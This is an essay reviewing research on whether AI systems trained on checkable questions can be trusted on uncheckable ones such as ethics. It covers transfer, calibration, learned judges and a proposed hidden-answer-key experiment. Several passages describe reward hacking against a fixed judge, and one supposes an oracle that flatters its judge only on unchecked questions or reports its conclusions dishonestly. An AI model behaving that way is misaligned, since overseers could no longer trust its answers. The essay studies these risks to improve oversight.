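If a teacher is right 60% of the time, a larger student trained on its labels 72%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 0.6 of the gap. Researchers call this improvement over the teacher weak-to-strong generalisation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for it. Noise in the labels prevents a student with no earlier training from finding a good solution, while a student that has already learned a lot starts close enough to one to overcome the teacher's bias. On this account,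 the labels mainly bring out abilities that the student already has.

Progress has been fast on a small version of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that held the correct labels, which would be impossible for questions without labels. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a full-sized commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

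In these experiments, the teacher labelled much the same kind of question that the student later faced. Transfer from checkable questions to the rest is harder, because the oracle gets no labels on the questions that matter.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that excel at mathematics and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter most, so the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in different ways on the same mathematics problems. They trained one version by reinforcement learning with an answer key and another to copy a larger model's worked solutions.

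| Test (% correct) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Copying solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both versions improved at mathematics and science, but the one trained by copying got worse at the other two skills. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less, which may be why it preserved more general ability. All four tests can be marked mechanically, so this is transfer from one checkable subject to others.

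Transfer may also depend on whether two subjects call for the same kind of reasoning. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. Solutions that shared a method helped more in all 40 comparisons. One method was the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Geometry problems that use this principle should therefore be better practice for number theory problems that use it than number theory problems that use another method. If the same holds outside mathematics, an oracle trained on proofs might get better at finding contradictions in a moral argument but not at weighing one duty against another.

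Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's replies to another model's.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with an answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
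| Questions from many subjects, with reference answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score 45% as much as training on conversation did, and the Arena-Hard score 71% as much. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training against the answer key did, perhaps because the reward model had learned something about correctness from human preferences.

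But the conversation scores measure an AI judge's approval, so they can't show whether the answers became truer. Bowkis and colleagues add that success at tasks such as writing is weak evidence of transfer to harder ones. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers have probably trained models on similar tasks directly.

### Does honesty carry over?

Even if knowledge doesn't transfer, a system might learn to judge more accurately how likely its answers are to be right. The forecasting model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* was rewarded for both accuracy and well-judged confidence, and its stated confidence also became more reliable on tests of factual knowledge and graduate-level science. But transfer was inconsistent even between kinds of forecast. Training only on questions with free-form answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, did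 not improve yes-or-no forecasts.

A model can also have reliable confidence in a field it knows little about. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes training a model with proper scoring rules on scientific hypotheses. In a field left out of training, the model still gave probabilities on the right scale, but it lacked the knowledge to rank the hypotheses. If half the hypotheses in a field are true, an oracle that gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which ones are true.

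Bad habits, such as guessing, can carry over too. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, created mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Ordinary reinforcement learning could make models more than 80% less likely to decline to answer such problems, as one would expect when the reward never penalises guessing. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this drop, and the benefit extended to factual questions. But the researchers knew which problems were unanswerable because they had made them that way.

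It is still unclear how common this damage is. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether models that go through a complete training process invent more facts.

### Extending trust from science to philosophy

The Forethought essay mentioned earlier, a guest post, describes a plan that relies on transfer deliberately. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, credits the plan to Carl Shulman:

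1. Developers train several superintelligent systems that follow different rules of reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles.
2. They find out which systems do best on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the systems with the best records, and trust the answers or look for a mix of several systems' views.

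Human evolution gives some reason to hope that training on checkable questions carries over. It produced a general ability to reason that people could apply to philosophy, even though it never rewarded anyone for solving philosophical puzzles. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

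The main objection is that good reasoning may differ between fields where answers can be checked and fields where they can't. Science may mostly require simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may require the right intuitions to start from. A system with the wrong intuitions could reason its way to a consistent set of false moral beliefs.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen but argues that the plan gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. If a system with excellent methods in every checkable field still can't do philosophy, it is hard to see how people could be confident that any system can. A superintelligent system might also start with better intuitions, because it would lack human biases such as failing to grasp how much worse a huge disaster is than a small one.

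This reply gives a reason to prefer the plan to its rivals, but even the best available plan may fail. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that people should adjust for known differences between the fields instead of simply extrapolating. Bentham's Bulldog suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. The newsletter reader also wanted to ask whether the systems' rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. Both checks would help catch a system that had gone badly wrong, but they bring back human judgement, including any mistakes that people share.

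The plan also has no way to choose between systems that tie. Suppose five systems forecast equally well, and three conclude that we have duties to future people while two conclude that we don't. Their forecasting records give no reason to side with the three. A good record also doesn't show that a system will report its conclusions honestly where nobody can check them, which Carlsmith considers the harder part of the problem.

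### Correcting a learned judge with a few checks

Anchoring depends less on good habits carrying over from checkable questions, because a learned judge rewards the oracle on every question. But if the judge never changes, its scores eventually become a poor measure of answer quality. Gao and colleagues found this with reward models, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same for ordinary AI judges.

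Reddy M and Karmakar tested whether occasional checks prevent this. They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. A learned judge, trained on 1,600 programs with known test results, scored each program from surface features without running it. In two of the four runs, the researchers updated the judge every 25 steps using a tenth of the recent programs. In all four, they also executed every program to record its true score.

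| Source of the reward | Reward at the end | True score at the end | Best true score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Learned judge, updated with another AI model's opinions | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Learned judge, updated with real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

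With the fixed judge, the true score fell by 90% from its peak, and the model ended up writing useless fragments. Checking a tenth of the programs gave a final score about six times as high, or 86% of what full checking achieved. Real test results also worked better than another model's opinions, which were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are small program-writing tests, with only one run per reward. The true score also fell by a third from its peak in the run where every program was tested, so a bad judge can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. Some of that fall may be due to chance, since the peak is the best of many short stretches of training.

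The researchers had also hoped to use the judge's errors on checked programs to detect when the reward was drifting away from the truth. But the correlation between those errors and the actual gap between reward and truth was 0.06, and they had set 0.5 as the minimum for success. The corrections helped, but the errors they revealed could not be used to estimate how much was still wrong.

How developers use the checks also matters. In a separate test, showing an AI judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate, but training a small model to correct the scores reduced the average error by 59%. In simulated tasks, 300 checks on the judge's highest-ranked answers helped more than 3,000 checks on random answers did, but this advantage disappeared on real code.

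### Judges that report how sure they are

A judge might do less harm if it reported its uncertainty. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI. It reads a problem and an answer, then gives a probability that the answer is correct. The order of the options can sway it, so they ask the question in both orders and average the results. They then correct the probability p with

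log-odds after correction = a × log-odds before correction + b

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The researchers chose a and b using 1,024 answers whose correctness they knew, then kept them fixed. For example, if a were 1 and b were −1, a reported 80% would become about 60%.

They used these probabilities as the reward for a small model learning competition mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when it trained on the answer key and 72.8% when the rewards were random. The judge therefore worked about as well as the answer key, which it never saw. It is less clear that better calibration was the reason, because training with a more ordinary judge built on the same underlying model gave 75.5%, and chance could explain the difference.

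The judge did worse when the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model usually failed. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. Training with the judge raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 for training with the answer key, but each result comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

A judge can become overconfident in this way even if it is as good at spotting mistakes as before. Suppose half the answers used for calibration were right. When the judge reports 80%, it has seen evidence that is four times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. If only 17% of answers to harder problems are right, the same evidence justifies much less confidence:

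odds = (0.17 ÷ 0.83) × 4 ≈ 0.82, which is a probability of about 45%

Applying the correction to a different subject also causes errors. When it was fitted on mathematics, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by an average of about 5 points on mathematics, 7 to 9 on general knowledge, instruction-following and science, and 14 on programming. Refitting the correction with 100 programming answers reduced the programming gap to 9 points. Refitting isn't possible for question 5, because there aren't even 100 answers that anyone knows to be right.

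### Checked questions are not a random sample

Reddy M and Karmakar could have run any of their programs, so the 10% they checked came from the same kind of problem as the rest. Developers of an oracle can't choose as freely, because they can check forecasts for next month but not for 2060, and the results of experiments that have been run but not of those that haven't.

Suppose developers can check 10% of an oracle's questions, and the learned judge is right on 95% of those but only 60% of the others. Developers would measure the judge's accuracy as 95%, while its accuracy across all questions is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60%, or 63.5%. Checking more questions of the same kind would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the lower accuracy on the others.

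Training can widen this difference, because an oracle that tells the judge what the judge wants to hear only on unchecked questions loses no reward on the checked ones and can get more on the rest. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that systems and their judges may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or declines.

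Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well training transfers to a task that nobody can score. In their example, developers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training may not help, and good predictions won't reveal the problem. Developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts transfer or a better way to score the real task.

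### Hiding an answer key

Researchers could measure the difference between checked and unchecked questions by treating a checkable field as if it were uncheckable:

1. Choose several fields with answer keys, such as mathematics, medicine, forecasting and programming, and lock one key away. Suppose it is the one for programming.
2. Train the oracle on all the fields with a learned judge. Use checks to correct the judge in the open fields, but let it score programs without any correction.
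3. Decide when to stop training, and settle every other choice, without looking at the locked key.
4. Open the key and mark the programs, including those from earlier points in training.
5. Repeat the experiment with a different field locked each time.

Two comparison runs would help separate transfer from anchoring. One oracle would train with the programming key, and another would get no programming practice. Suppose the results were as follows.

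| Training | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Other fields only | 50% |
| All fields, with the programming key locked | 52% |
| All fields, with the programming key open | 60% |

The oracle with the locked key would have gained 12 of the 20 points possible with the key, ten from transfer and only two from the judge's uncorrected scores. If the judge had given the final programs an average 75% chance of being right, it would also have been overconfident by 23 points. Marking the earlier programs would show whether accuracy had peaked and then fallen while the judge's scores kept rising.

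Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Huan and colleagues measured transfer to programming, but they didn't use a judge to reward their model's programs during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how well their judge's calibration carried over to programming, but they didn't use the judge's scores to train a model on programming.

Programming may be too easy a test, because programs look checkable. An oracle that had learned to be careful wherever a check seemed likely would do well on programming questions and might still behave differently on ethics. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on finished research whose results came out after the model's training data ends, or on questions that only experts can judge.

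Finished research could provide test cases for Question 4. Researchers could collect pairs of plans that were both later carried out, keep the results hidden while a judge rewarded the oracle's recommendations, and then check how often the oracle had chosen the better plan. Both plans in each pair would need to have been funded, so the test would leave out many of the plans that funders reject.

Question 5, on ethics, has no answer key, so developers can't directly measure the judge's errors on it. The nearest substitute is to withhold the answer keys for other fields from training and measure how the judge's errors change as those fields become less like the ones it was trained on. If the errors grew steadily, developers should expect large errors in ethics. If they stayed small, developers would have some reason to trust the judge there, although the experiment would only have covered fields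 that have answer keys.
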